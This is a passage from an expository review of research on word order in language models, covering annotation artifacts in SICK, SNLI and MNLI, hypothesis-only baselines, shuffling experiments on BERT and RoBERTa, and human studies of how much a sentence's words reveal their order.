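In SICK's entailment task, Marelli and colleagues got 56.2% by setting thresholds on word overlap alone, slightly less than the 56.7% for always answering "neutral". One reason is that many contradictions come from inserting "not", which leaves nearly all the words the same.

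One team in the competition found that checking for negative words detects 86.4% of the contradictions. Marelli and colleagues call this approach "very brittle" and point out that it would have failed if they had also negated some of the sentences with rearranged words.

The 86.4% figure doesn't count false alarms. Negated sentences also appear in pairs that are unrelated rather than contradictory, such as "A man is jumping into an empty pool" and "There is no biker jumping in the air". In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. On SICK, it did no better than always answering "neutral". Negation therefore seems to help on SICK only when combined with what the two sentences share.

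Methods that combine such cues get close to the best systems. Bestgen's word differences gave 80.0% on SICK entailment, against 84.6% for the winner of the competition. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) trained a logistic regression on 17 features, including word matches adjusted for negation and relations such as synonymy and antonymy. It scored 83% on SICK and 96% on a version without the neutral pairs, where RoBERTa scored 98%. The method isn't order-blind, because it uses a parser to link words with their modifiers, but it shows that a few features can separate most of SICK's entailments from its contradictions.

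SNLI and MNLI have a different weakness, which comes from asking people to write sentences to order. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers fell back on a few habits:

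- For a true hypothesis, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument".
- For a possible one, they added a detail or a purpose, which made words like "tall" and "because" common.
- For a false one, they used words like "nobody" and "no", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity in a photograph.

The SNLI guidelines may have encouraged this. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true hypothesis for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment.

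Some of these words nearly determine the label. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 SNLI hypotheses with "Nobody", and all were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, but there are many of them. A hypothesis's length also helps predict its label, and reordering the words doesn't change the length. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, while a similar share of those with five words or fewer are entailments.

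Both groups measured how far one can get from the hypothesis alone:

| Dataset | Most common label | Word and word-pair classifier | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, same kinds of source as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, new kinds of source | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

The classifier of Gururangan and colleagues uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it gets a little information about word order. The recurrent network of Poliak and colleagues can use the full word order of the hypothesis, yet it scores only two or three points higher. The models and some of the test items differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of word order, but most of the information that gives away the answers seems to come from which words occur.

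Order matters most clearly in entailment when it determines who did what to whom. "The dog chased the man" doesn't entail "the man chased the dog", though both use the same words. Gururangan and colleagues found that in SNLI, all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise for 8.8% of entailments, but for only 0.2% of neutral and contradictory items. So at most one in 500 of the non-entailments could be a rearrangement of words from the premise. Since the three labels are about equally common, a model that answered "entailment" whenever it found complete overlap would be right on about 96% of those items. Order can also matter when the hypothesis contains new words, so the total share of items that depend on order could be higher.

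The giveaway words can hide an advantage that order-sensitive models have. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They tested three models that receive both sentences. The Decomposable Attention Model (DAM) matches similar words across the two sentences, compares them and adds up the results. Its basic form ignores word order. ESIM uses recurrent networks, and DIIN applies a convolutional network to a grid that compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other.

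| Model | SNLI, easy / hard | MNLI (same sources), easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| DAM (order-blind) | 92.4 / 69.4 | 85.3 / 55.8 |
| ESIM (order-sensitive) | 92.6 / 71.3 | 86.2 / 59.3 |
| DIIN (order-sensitive) | 93.4 / 72.7 | 87.6 / 64.1 |

DIIN beats DAM by 2.3 points on easy MNLI items and by 8.3 points on hard ones. ESIM's lead over DAM also grows, from 0.9 points to 3.5. These models differ in more than their use of order, and scores of around 90% on the easy items leave less room for a gap. Still, this is the pattern we would expect if giveaway words let an order-blind model like DAM keep up on items where it would otherwise fall behind.

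Removing the easy items wouldn't produce a fair test. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. Many easy items are also good examples of entailment, since a dog is an animal. In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) instead built a new set of items that a model can't solve from knowledge of words alone.

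### How a transformer matches words

A transformer fine-tuned on sentence pairs can exploit word overlap between the sentences through its attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head separately sets how much information a word takes from every other word. Pham and colleagues looked for heads that link similar words across the two sentences in QNLI, a GLUE task in which a model classifies whether a passage answers a question. For example, the question "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" is paired with a passage containing "Phillips managed Apollo from January 1964".

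"Out of Order" (Pham et al., 2021) examined 1,776 pairs in which RoBERTa correctly judged that the passage answered the question, even when the question's words were shuffled in five different ways. For each pair, the study took the three strongest links that each attention head made between question and passage, and picked the head whose linked words had the most similar spelling. In 1,453 pairs, that head's three links joined nearly identical words, such as "manage" and "managed", with both the shuffled and the original question. Only 15 of the model's 144 heads were picked in these pairs, and three of them accounted for 87% of the matching. The same three heads did most of the matching in models fine-tuned on QQP, RTE and MRPC, probably because all four models started from the same pretrained RoBERTa.

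Pham and colleagues then switched off the 15 matching heads and tested the model on 5,000 QNLI items that the intact model had answered correctly, half with each label. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 97.0% when they switched off 15 random heads instead. Switching off the random heads lowered accuracy by between one and three points across the different groups of items. By this measure, the matching heads account for about half of the model's advantage over guessing.

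With these heads switched off, the model mainly went wrong by accepting passages that don't answer the question. Its accuracy stayed at about 91% on answered questions but was 77.9% on an equal mix of answered and unanswered ones, which implies roughly 65% on the unanswered questions. If the heads only helped the model to recognise answers by their shared words, switching them off should mostly have made it miss answers. The model may have relied on the heads to detect that important words from the question were missing from a passage.

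The comparison with random heads probably also exaggerates the importance of matching. Nine of the 15 heads are in the first three of RoBERTa's 12 layers, and every later layer depends on their output. Some of the damage may therefore come from losing early heads, regardless of their function, so switching off random heads from the same layers would have been a fairer control.

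## What happens to scores when the words are shuffled?

A shuffling test randomly reorders the words in a model's input and measures how much the score changes. The shuffled input contains the same words, so a drop in the score comes from the change in order. This isolates the effect of word order better than comparing two models that also differ in size and training.

Researchers have shuffled words at three stages:

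- Shuffling only the test items shows how far the answers of an ordinarily trained model depend on word order.
- Shuffling the fine-tuning data as well shows how much of a task a model can do from the words alone.
- Shuffling the pretraining text shows whether a model needs natural word order while it learns the language. The model then fine-tunes on ordinary sentences, so it can still learn to use order before the test.

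### Shuffling only the test items

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a related transformer) on seven GLUE tasks in the usual way, then shuffled one sentence in each test item. They shuffled the question in QNLI, the hypothesis in RTE, and the first sentence of each pair in QQP, MRPC and STS-B. They left the other sentence or passage intact, so a model could still match the shuffled words against normal text.

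Six of the tasks have two possible answers. For these, Pham and colleagues selected items in the same way as for their QNLI experiment with the matching heads, keeping only correctly answered ones, half with each label. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and guessing gives 50%. They define a sensitivity score

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b),

where p is the accuracy after shuffling and b is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 0 means that shuffling changed no answers, and a score of 1 means that it reduced the model to guessing. On QNLI, accuracy fell to 89.42%, so s = (100 − 89.42) / (100 − 50) = 0.21.

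| Task | Accuracy after shuffling words | Sensitivity s | Accuracy after shuffling three-word blocks | Accuracy after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 50.7 | 0.99 | 56.4 | 71.8 |
| RTE (entailment) | 75.7 | 0.49 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 83.2 | 0.34 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 83.9 | 0.32 | 89.4 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 84.0 | 0.32 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
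| QNLI (question answering) | 89.4 | 0.21 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

Pham and colleagues emphasise that, outside CoLA, the models keep 75% to 90% of their correct answers after shuffling. This overstates the models' insensitivity to word order, because guessing would keep 50%. On RTE, shuffling removed about half of the models' advantage over guessing, though the RTE figure is the least certain because only 144 items met the selection criteria for RoBERTa.

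Selecting only items the model already answers correctly raises the sensitivity scores, because shuffling can lower accuracy on those items but not raise it. On the full test set, some wrong answers would become right and offset part of the loss.

On CoLA, the models labelled most of the shuffled sentences ungrammatical. That is usually the right answer for a shuffled sentence, but it counts as an error here because the score uses the original labels. These models can therefore detect disturbed word order when their training rewards it, so an inability to do so doesn't explain their low sensitivity on the other tasks.

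STS-B uses similarity ratings from 0 to 5 instead of right or wrong answers, so Pham and colleagues used nearly all of its items and measured the correlation between predicted and human ratings. Shuffling lowered the correlation from 89.67 to 87.80. The predicted ratings also had nearly the same distribution as before, which matters because a correlation could stay high even if shuffling lowered every rating by the same amount. The correlation fell more for the larger version of RoBERTa, from 90.43 to 85.47.

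Swapping two random nouns leaves more of the grammar intact. "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" Pham and colleagues conclude that the models hardly changed their predictions even though the meaning had changed. But nobody relabelled the swapped items, and the original label is still correct for many of them. A positive film review usually stays positive when two of its nouns are swapped, and two questions that weren't duplicates rarely become duplicates.

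In the paraphrase tasks, then, a swap could make the label wrong mainly for the half of the items labeled as duplicates or paraphrases. Even if all the changed answers were in that half, the models rejected at most 26% of the altered duplicates in QQP and 7% of the altered paraphrases in MRPC. Those rates are low if most swaps change the meaning as much as the one in the marijuana example does, but we would need new human labels to find out how many do.

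Pham and colleagues also tested ANLI, a harder entailment dataset with three labels. RoBERTa's accuracy on the selected items fell from 100% to 57.7%. Guessing gives 33.3%, so its sensitivity was 0.63, higher than on any GLUE task except CoLA. This may partly be because RoBERTa does badly on ANLI. It answered only 51% of the items correctly before shuffling, so many of those correct answers were probably lucky and could easily change with any change to the input.

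### Does more sensitivity help?

If the benchmarks rewarded using word order, making a model more sensitive to order should raise its score. Pham and colleagues tried this by first training RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two random words swapped. It reached about 95% accuracy on held-out sentences. They then fine-tuned it on each GLUE task as before.

| Task | Sensitivity, before / after extra training | Benchmark accuracy, before / after |
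|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.38 / 0.72 | 72.20 / 73.21 |
| MRPC | 0.32 / 0.54 | 87.25 / 87.31 |
| SST-2 | 0.31 / 0.46 | 94.50 / 94.22 |
| QQP | 0.25 / 0.46 | 91.12 / 91.19 |
| QNLI | 0.18 / 0.35 | 92.57 / 92.71 |

Sensitivity to word order nearly doubled on RTE, QQP and QNLI and rose by 69% on MRPC and 48% on SST-2, while accuracy barely changed. The largest accuracy gain, one point on RTE, is about three of its 277 items, though Pham and colleagues present the results as an improvement on most tasks.

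This fits the view that the benchmarks contain few items where using word order would help. But it's weaker evidence than it looks, because the extra task trains a model to detect damaged sentences. A model could become very good at that without getting any better at identifying who did what in an intact sentence.

### A hundred shuffles of each sentence

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, trained several entailment models on ordinary MNLI data. They then shuffled both the premise and the hypothesis of each test item in 100 different ways, never leaving a word in its original position. For 98.7% of MNLI items, at least one of the 100 shuffles led the large version of RoBERTa to the correct label, while its accuracy on the intact items was only 90.6%.

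The 98.7% figure is weak evidence about word order. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would almost certainly pick the correct one at least once in 100 tries, so it would score practically 100% on this measure. Sinha and colleagues note that the figure approaches 100% as the number of shuffles grows.

Their averages are more informative. When RoBERTa labelled the intact item correctly, it also labelled 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly. For items it got wrong when intact but right in at least one shuffle, the share was 38.3%. A bag-of-words model would score 100% and 0%, since it would never change its answer, and random guessing would give about 33% for both. RoBERTa's 70.7% is between the bag-of-words and random scores, and applying the formula of Pham and colleagues to it gives a sensitivity of about 0.44, close to their result for RTE.

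Older order-sensitive models behaved more like bag-of-words models. InferSent, the recurrent model that did well on SICK entailment, kept the correct label in 84.2% of shuffles, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.24. This suggests that some order-sensitive models in the early comparisons made little use of order, at least on entailment.

Shuffling sometimes leaves neighbouring words together by chance, and models did better on shuffles that preserved more of these pairs. But even on the shuffles that preserved the fewest pairs, the transformers gave the correct label about 66% of the time. RoBERTa also kept the correct label in 72.6% of shuffles on a Chinese entailment dataset, so the effect isn't limited to English.

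Sinha and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs while still learning the normal task. Its accuracy on intact MNLI items stayed at about 91%, but the share of items it labelled correctly in at least one shuffled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. A share so close to one-third suggests that the model gave nearly all shuffled pairs the same label. As with Pham and colleagues' extra training, learning to recognise scrambled text neither harmed nor noticeably improved the benchmark score.

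### What is the right answer for a shuffled sentence?

Both groups consider it a failure when a model gives a shuffled sentence its original label. Pham and colleagues expect a model that truly understands language to reject a shuffled sentence or, if it can't, to guess at random. Sinha and colleagues argue that a scrambled sentence doesn't state anything that could be true or false, so the entailment task is "technically undefined" for it.

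But if there is no correct answer, keeping the original label isn't wrong, and it may be the most sensible response. Pham and colleagues shuffled one RTE hypothesis into "people in million 33.5 live Tokyo About" (misspelling corrected). Most readers would take this to mean that about 33.5 million people live in Tokyo. The premise supports that claim, so a model that is highly sensitive to word order could infer the probable original order and reasonably answer "entailment".

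Such guesses may often be possible. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) reports that people and a language model could tell who did what without word order in about 85% to 90% of sampled sentences.

Sinha and colleagues gave 200 shuffled MNLI pairs to two experts in entailment, one of them a linguist, who labelled 58% and 38% correctly. The pairs included only shuffles that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, so its score was 100% by design, which weakens the paper's conclusion that people do much worse than RoBERTa. Half of the pairs came from items that RoBERTa had got wrong when intact. On the other half, the better expert scored 65%, not far below RoBERTa's average of 70.7% over all shuffles of such items. The other expert scored 41%, and with scores this far apart, two people are too few to establish how well humans do.

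Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, tested whether models keep their answers after shuffling when the original order is easy to recover. They trained a model to unscramble sentences and used it to estimate how much the shuffled words reveal about the original order. For seven tasks, they then shuffled the words in items RoBERTa had answered correctly and checked whether its answers changed.

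Overall, RoBERTa was more likely to keep its answer when the order was easier to recover. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval just includes zero (−0.09 to 3.67). The differences between tasks are more useful:

- On SST-2 and MRPC, RoBERTa kept its answers about equally often whether or not the order was recoverable, which suggests that those answers hardly depend on order.
- On BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and COPA (choosing the more plausible cause or effect), it kept far fewer when the order was hard to recover.
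- On RTE, its consistency fell almost to chance for the sentences that were hardest to unscramble.

A model can keep the same label after the words are shuffled for different reasons. On sentiment, word order usually doesn't matter. On entailment, the model may have inferred the original order, and a test-time shuffle can't easily distinguish this from ignoring order.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) avoids the problem of undefined answers by rearranging the parts of a sentence in ways that preserve its meaning. The correct answer stays the same, so a model that changes its answer is making a mistake. This can show that a model is too sensitive to order, but not whether it is sensitive enough.

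### Shuffling during fine-tuning as well

Whether a model ignores word order or infers it matters less when evaluating a benchmark. If a model can answer an item correctly from an unordered list of words, that item doesn't require the order as input. The best way to test this is to train the model on shuffled sentences, so that they are familiar at test time.

In *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, Hessel and Schofield (2021) fine-tuned the ordinary pretrained BERT on GLUE with the words of every text in random order, choosing a new order on each pass through the training data. They shuffled the test items too, and they call this method BoW-BERT. BoW-BERT's answer can vary with the random order it receives, so it isn't strictly order-blind, but that order carries no information about the original sentence. For comparison, they give the scores of the best bag-of-words entry on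 the GLUE leaderboard at the time, which averages GloVe vectors.

| Task | BERT | BoW-BERT | Averaged GloVe vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 89.1 | 87.5 | 79.1 |
| MNLI (same sources) | 84.2 | 79.8 | 56.0 |
| QNLI | 90.6 | 86.2 | 72.1 |
| STS-B (correlation) | 87.3 | 81.8 | 61.2 |
| SST-2 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| MRPC | 82.8 | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| RTE | 68.4 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| CoLA (correlation) | 50.7 | 14.3 | 0.0 |

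BoW-BERT loses less than five points on QQP, MNLI and QNLI. It loses more on RTE and MRPC, and each point lost there matters more, because scores on those tasks are closer to what a model gets by always giving the same answer. On RTE, where guessing gives about 50%, BoW-BERT keeps a little over half of BERT's advantage over guessing.

On MNLI, BERT scores 28 points higher than averaged GloVe vectors, and BoW-BERT gets 24 of those points without the original word order. Most of BERT's lead there must therefore come from other sources, such as its pretrained knowledge of words and its ability to compare the words of the two sentences directly. BoW-BERT gets only about half of the lead on SST-2 and a little less than half on RTE.

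The losses may overstate the value of word order, because Hessel and Schofield also lowercased the text and removed the punctuation. A question mark, a quotation mark or a capital letter on a name can help with some items. Losing these cues could partly explain why RoBERTa, which distinguishes capital letters, lost more than BERT. RoBERTa's scores fell from 87.3% to 81.1% on MNLI and from 95.8% to 85.5% on SST-2. RoBERTa may also have lost more because it makes better use of word order.

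GLUE's diagnostic set shows where losing word order lowers scores. The scores are correlations with the correct labels, multiplied by 100, so zero is chance level. On double negation, as in "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", BERT scored 31.7 and BoW-BERT scored −4.3. BoW-BERT also scored lower than BERT on quantifiers (46.1 against 61.8) and on the order of events, as in "Mary left before John entered" (−8.6 against 8.0). Each category covers only a small part of the 1,100 examples, so the exact figures are noisy.

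Surprisingly, the score hardly changed on the broad group of examples about grammatical structure, which includes who did what to whom. BERT scored 39.2 and BoW-BERT 39.1. These examples may still depend on order. A score of 39 leaves many errors, and the examples ordinary BERT got right may mainly be those that don't need order.

Hessel and Schofield also tried three classification tasks outside GLUE. Shuffling lowered BERT's score by about one point on detecting offensive social media posts and on predicting which Reddit posts would be controversial. On medical transcripts, BoW-BERT was more accurate than ordinary BERT (34.3% against 30.1%). The transcripts average 578 words or word pieces, and BERT can process only 512 at a time. Shuffling may have helped by giving the model a sample of words from the whole transcript instead of only the beginning.

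### Shuffling the pretraining text

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa learns from a large body of text by predicting hidden words. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, repeated this stage on text from books and Wikipedia, with the words of every sentence in random order. They then fine-tuned the model on unshuffled task data.

They also pretrained a RoBERTa on normal text and fine-tuned it, both without position information, which makes it a true bag-of-words model. Besides GLUE, they used PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, so word order often decides whether the two sentences are paraphrases.

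| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining | No position information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 86.1 | 72.8 |
| MNLI (same sources) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 68.5 | 54.8 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |

On QQP, the model pretrained on shuffled words scored within 0.3 points of the normal one. Its average drop across these tasks was 3.3 points. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled blocks of up to four words instead of single words, the average drop was only 1.3 points, and PAWS accuracy was 94.3%, almost the same as with normal pretraining.

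PAWS does need word order, since the model without position information scored only 57.2%, close to the 56.6% of a RoBERTa fine-tuned from random weights. The shuffled model must therefore have learned to use order from the PAWS training data. To check this, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning data and tested on normal sentences. Accuracy fell only slightly on QQP and QNLI but noticeably on the other tasks, most of all on CoLA, RTE and PAWS.

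The last column of the table understates the score that words alone can achieve. BoW-BERT reached 79.8% on MNLI with no information about the original order, compared with 63.4% here. Part of the reason is that RoBERTa marks the boundary between two sentences only with a separator, so without position information it can't distinguish words in the premise from words in the hypothesis. BoW-BERT shuffles the words but still receives information about which sentence each word belongs to.

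The model pretrained without position information also learned little. On SST-2, a single-sentence task, it scored 83.2%, barely more than the 82.0% of the model with random starting weights. Shuffled pretraining was much more useful because it kept each sentence's words together. When Sinha and colleagues instead built their training text by drawing words at random from the whole collection, the model averaged 18 points below the normal one. They conclude that most of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together.

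The shuffled model was, however, much worse at grammar than the normally pretrained one. One test hides a verb and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the singular or plural form that agrees with the subject, in sentences where another noun stands between them. Guessing gives 50%. The normally pretrained model scored 91.2% and the shuffled one 59.0%. The shuffled model was 32 points lower on this test but only three or four points lower on most GLUE tasks, which is a good reason to doubt that GLUE scores measure much grammatical ability.

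Sinha and colleagues got a less clear result when they trained a small network to recover the grammatical links between words from each model's representations. It found 80.4% of the links for the normal model and 69.3% for the shuffled one. But it found 74.2% for the model trained on randomly drawn words, which had never seen a real sentence, so the small network probably learned much of the grammar from its own training. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) applied a different probe to the same shuffled RoBERTa and recovered at most 9.3% of the links, compared with 81.5% for BERT.

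Sinha and colleagues offer two interpretations. The benchmarks may be flawed, or people may rely less on word order than linguists assume, because knowledge of the world usually makes a sentence's meaning clear. The experiment doesn't show which is right. Hill and colleagues gave two similar explanations in 2016.

### How much order does shuffled text still contain?

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022) replied that the shuffled models still had some information about order. RoBERTa splits less common words into pieces before processing them, so "unhappily" might become "un", "happi" and "ly". Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order.

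This encourages a model to learn how consecutive positions are related. Short sentences add to the effect, because randomly shuffling a few words often leaves some original neighbours side by side. A model that has learned to use neighbouring positions starts fine-tuning on ordinary sentences with an advantage.

Abdou and colleagues trained small models to compare the two procedures. When whole words were shuffled, the models still learned a clear pattern in which nearby positions had similar vectors. Shuffling the pieces weakened this pattern but did not remove it. Abdou and colleagues attribute what remained to sentence length. Some words, such as "thank" in "thank you", are more common in short sentences, so a model can partly infer from a word how far away the end of the sentence is.

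They confirmed this with text made of randomly drawn words. The patterns disappeared when short and long sentences used the same word frequencies, and came back when the frequencies differed. According to *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026), the choice between shuffling words and shuffling pieces of words also affects comparisons between languages, because languages differ in how their words break into pieces.

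Abdou and colleagues also tested the original full-size models without fine-tuning them. They took the models' representations of two words from an ordinary sentence and trained a simple classifier to predict which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the shuffled one and 50% for the one without position information. This shows that the shuffled model carries information about position through to its output, but not that it had learned English word order, because the test sentences were in their normal order.

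Their last argument is about the choice of benchmark. They fine-tuned the same models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining | No position information |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause or effect) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| WiC (same sense of a word?) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
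| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WinoGrande (reference) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| WSC (reference of pronouns) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| ReCoRD (missing names in news) | 72.8 | 60.4 | 23.5 |

On WinoGrande, shuffled pretraining removed more than half of the model's advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. On WSC, the shuffled model did no better than the model without position information. Abdou and colleagues explain why order matters here with the sentence "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". A reader has to know who did the explaining to work out who "he" is, and only the word order shows that.

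The developers of WinoGrande and ReCoRD filtered out items that a model could solve from word associations. The large losses on both tasks suggest that this kind of filtering makes a benchmark depend more on word order. Some SuperGLUE tasks have small training sets, which give a model less chance to learn about order in fine-tuning. This could account for part of the loss on WSC, but it can't explain the loss on ReCoRD, which is the largest in the table even though ReCoRD has about 100,000 training examples.

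The reply weakens the claim that pretraining can do without word order, since the shuffled text still contained some. But it doesn't show that GLUE is a good test of word order. BoW-BERT had no access to the original order in fine-tuning or testing, yet came within five points of BERT on three GLUE tasks.

### Generative language models

Recent shuffling experiments on generative language models, which produce text word by word, mostly measure something other than accuracy on these benchmarks. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly pairs of models represent the same sentences. The average similarity was 0.47 for intact sentences, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to 0.44 when one model in each pair received paraphrases, and to 0.22 when that model received shuffled sentences.

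In the models' first layer, shuffled sentences matched almost as well as intact ones, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Hessel and Schofield had similarly found that later layers of BERT and RoBERTa are more sensitive to order. So shuffling can considerably change a model's internal representation of a sentence without changing its answer on a task such as sentiment analysis.

Other experiments train generative models on artificially reordered languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) and *Anything Goes?* (2025) reorder words by fixed rules, such as rearranging all sentences of the same length in the same way. A model could in principle learn to undo a fixed rule, so these experiments test which word orders are easy to learn, not how well a model does without word order.

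*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) gave language models scrambled strings of characters to restore. With subject–predicate patterns, the models often recovered the meaning but not the exact original order. This is further evidence that a correct answer on shuffled input doesn't show that a model ignores word order.

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled all the words in the reasoning that three models had written for competition mathematics problems. The models still gave the correct final answer 62% to 90% of the time. But that reasoning usually contains the answer, so the result is about how models extract an answer from a text, not how they understand a sentence.

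## Do the words of a sentence usually reveal their order?

Given only the words "bone", "chewed" and "dog", most people would guess that the dog did the chewing. Hill and colleagues' first explanation for the success of bag-of-words models assumes that most sentences are like this, so word order adds little to what we can infer from the words and our knowledge of the world. Researchers have tested how often the words alone determine the meaning, using both people and language models. Even if they usually do, a bag-of-words model may not be able to work out that meaning.

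### Who did what

The earlier estimate that people can do without word order in 85% to 90% of sentences comes from *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took clauses with one subject and one object from natural English text and reduced each to a verb and two nouns. They put the nouns in random order and changed verb forms that gave away the subject. Participants then chose the noun that did the action. In four runs, each with about 80 participants and at least 500 clauses, people chose correctly 88% to 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Russian marks the subject mainly by word endings, but with the endings removed, 79 Russian speakers were still right 86.7% of the time.

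Mahowald and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the same task in 30 languages, using static word vectors. Its median accuracy was 87%. But in languages that mark case, the network received the nouns with their case endings, which can reveal the answer. It averaged 89% in those languages and 82% in the others, so 82% is the better estimate of what the words alone reveal. That may be too low, though, since the network did unusually badly on Chinese (65% to 68%), possibly because the word vectors don't suit Chinese well.

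The paper concludes that grammar is necessary to show who did what in at most 10% to 15% of sentences. This estimate treats the error rate as the share of clauses that need grammar, but some correct answers were lucky guesses. "Petrarch meets Laura" needs word order, yet someone guessing at random will get it right half the time. If all the English errors came from random guesses, word order would be necessary in about 22% of the clauses. If they all came from clauses where the words suggest the wrong noun, the share would be 11%. The true share is probably between the two, minus any errors from inattention.

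Clauses with an animate subject and an inanimate object, such as "guys cooked food", were the easiest. Clauses with the reverse pattern, such as "shops have owners", were the hardest and make up about 5% of the English sample. Clauses with two animate nouns, about 10% of the sample, were also difficult because either person could often have done the action.

These figures exclude clauses with pronouns, which made up 85% of the original English sample. Many pronouns reveal their role by their form, as "they" and "them" do. Mahowald and colleagues checked 169 of the excluded clauses and found such a form in 66%. They assumed that people would get the other 34% right as often as clauses with two nouns, and so estimated that word order is redundant in about 95% of all clauses with a subject and an object. That assumption is doubtful because "you" and "it" have the same form in either role and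 reveal less than most nouns. Without word order, "you helped Anna" is hard to tell from "Anna helped you".

The experiment also tests only one of the things that word order conveys. Participants didn't have to work out which adjective belonged to which noun, what "not" applied to, or which of several verbs a noun went with. Errors would also accumulate in a longer sentence. If people guessed each of three relationships correctly 89% of the time, independently, they would get all three right only 70% of the time. On the other hand, participants didn't see the rest of the sentence or the surrounding text, which would often have helped.

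### Searching for the likeliest order

Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tried to recover the order of whole sentences. Their method searches for the order to which GPT-2 gives the highest probability. GPT-2 assigns each word a probability based on the words before it, so the cost of an order is

−Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

and the most probable order has the lowest cost. Twelve different words have 479 million possible orders, too many to check. The search therefore starts with a random order and improves it in rounds:

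1. It cuts the sentence at three to five points and considers ways to rearrange the pieces between the cuts.
2. It estimates how much each rearrangement would lower the cost, reusing the probabilities that GPT-2 computed for the current order.
3. GPT-2 computes the actual cost of 128 of the most promising candidates.
4. If the best candidate costs less than the current order, it becomes the new current order.

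The search stops after 128 rounds without an improvement. Moving whole pieces helps because a half-sorted sentence often contains correct phrases in the wrong places.

Whitammer and colleagues measured success with BLEU, a score for how many short runs of words two texts share, where 100 means they are identical. On 2,416 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the search scored 50.0, compared with 47.1 for the best earlier method using the same GPT-2. GPT-2 rated the recovered orders slightly better on average than the originals (5.19 per word against 5.22, where lower is better). So the search often found an order that GPT-2 rates as highly as the original but that differs from the one the writer used.

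Recovery was much better for short sentences, and worst for scientific abstracts. The table gives BLEU scores for sentences without punctuation.

| Words in sentence | Yelp reviews | Wikipedia | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 81.5 | 77.4 | 75.0 |
| 10–19 | 69.5 | 67.4 | 51.6 |
| 20–29 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| 30–39 | 35.7 | 38.8 | 27.2 |
| 40–49 | 24.7 | 31.4 | 23.1 |

A recovered sentence can have a low BLEU score and still keep its meaning, as when "Smyth and Daly" becomes "Daly and Smyth". Three people therefore compared 250 of the Wikipedia sentences with their recovered versions. Only 47 were identical. For sentences of 10 to 19 words, the most common length, almost half of the recovered versions had the same or a similar meaning, and the share fell sharply for longer sentences.

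Whitammer and colleagues conclude that the words of a sentence can "rarely" form another sentence with substantially different information. Their ratings don't establish this, since more than half of the recovered sentences of ordinary length had lost the original meaning. The ratings also don't show that more than half of such sentences are ambiguous without order, because some recovered versions got low ratings for being unreadable.

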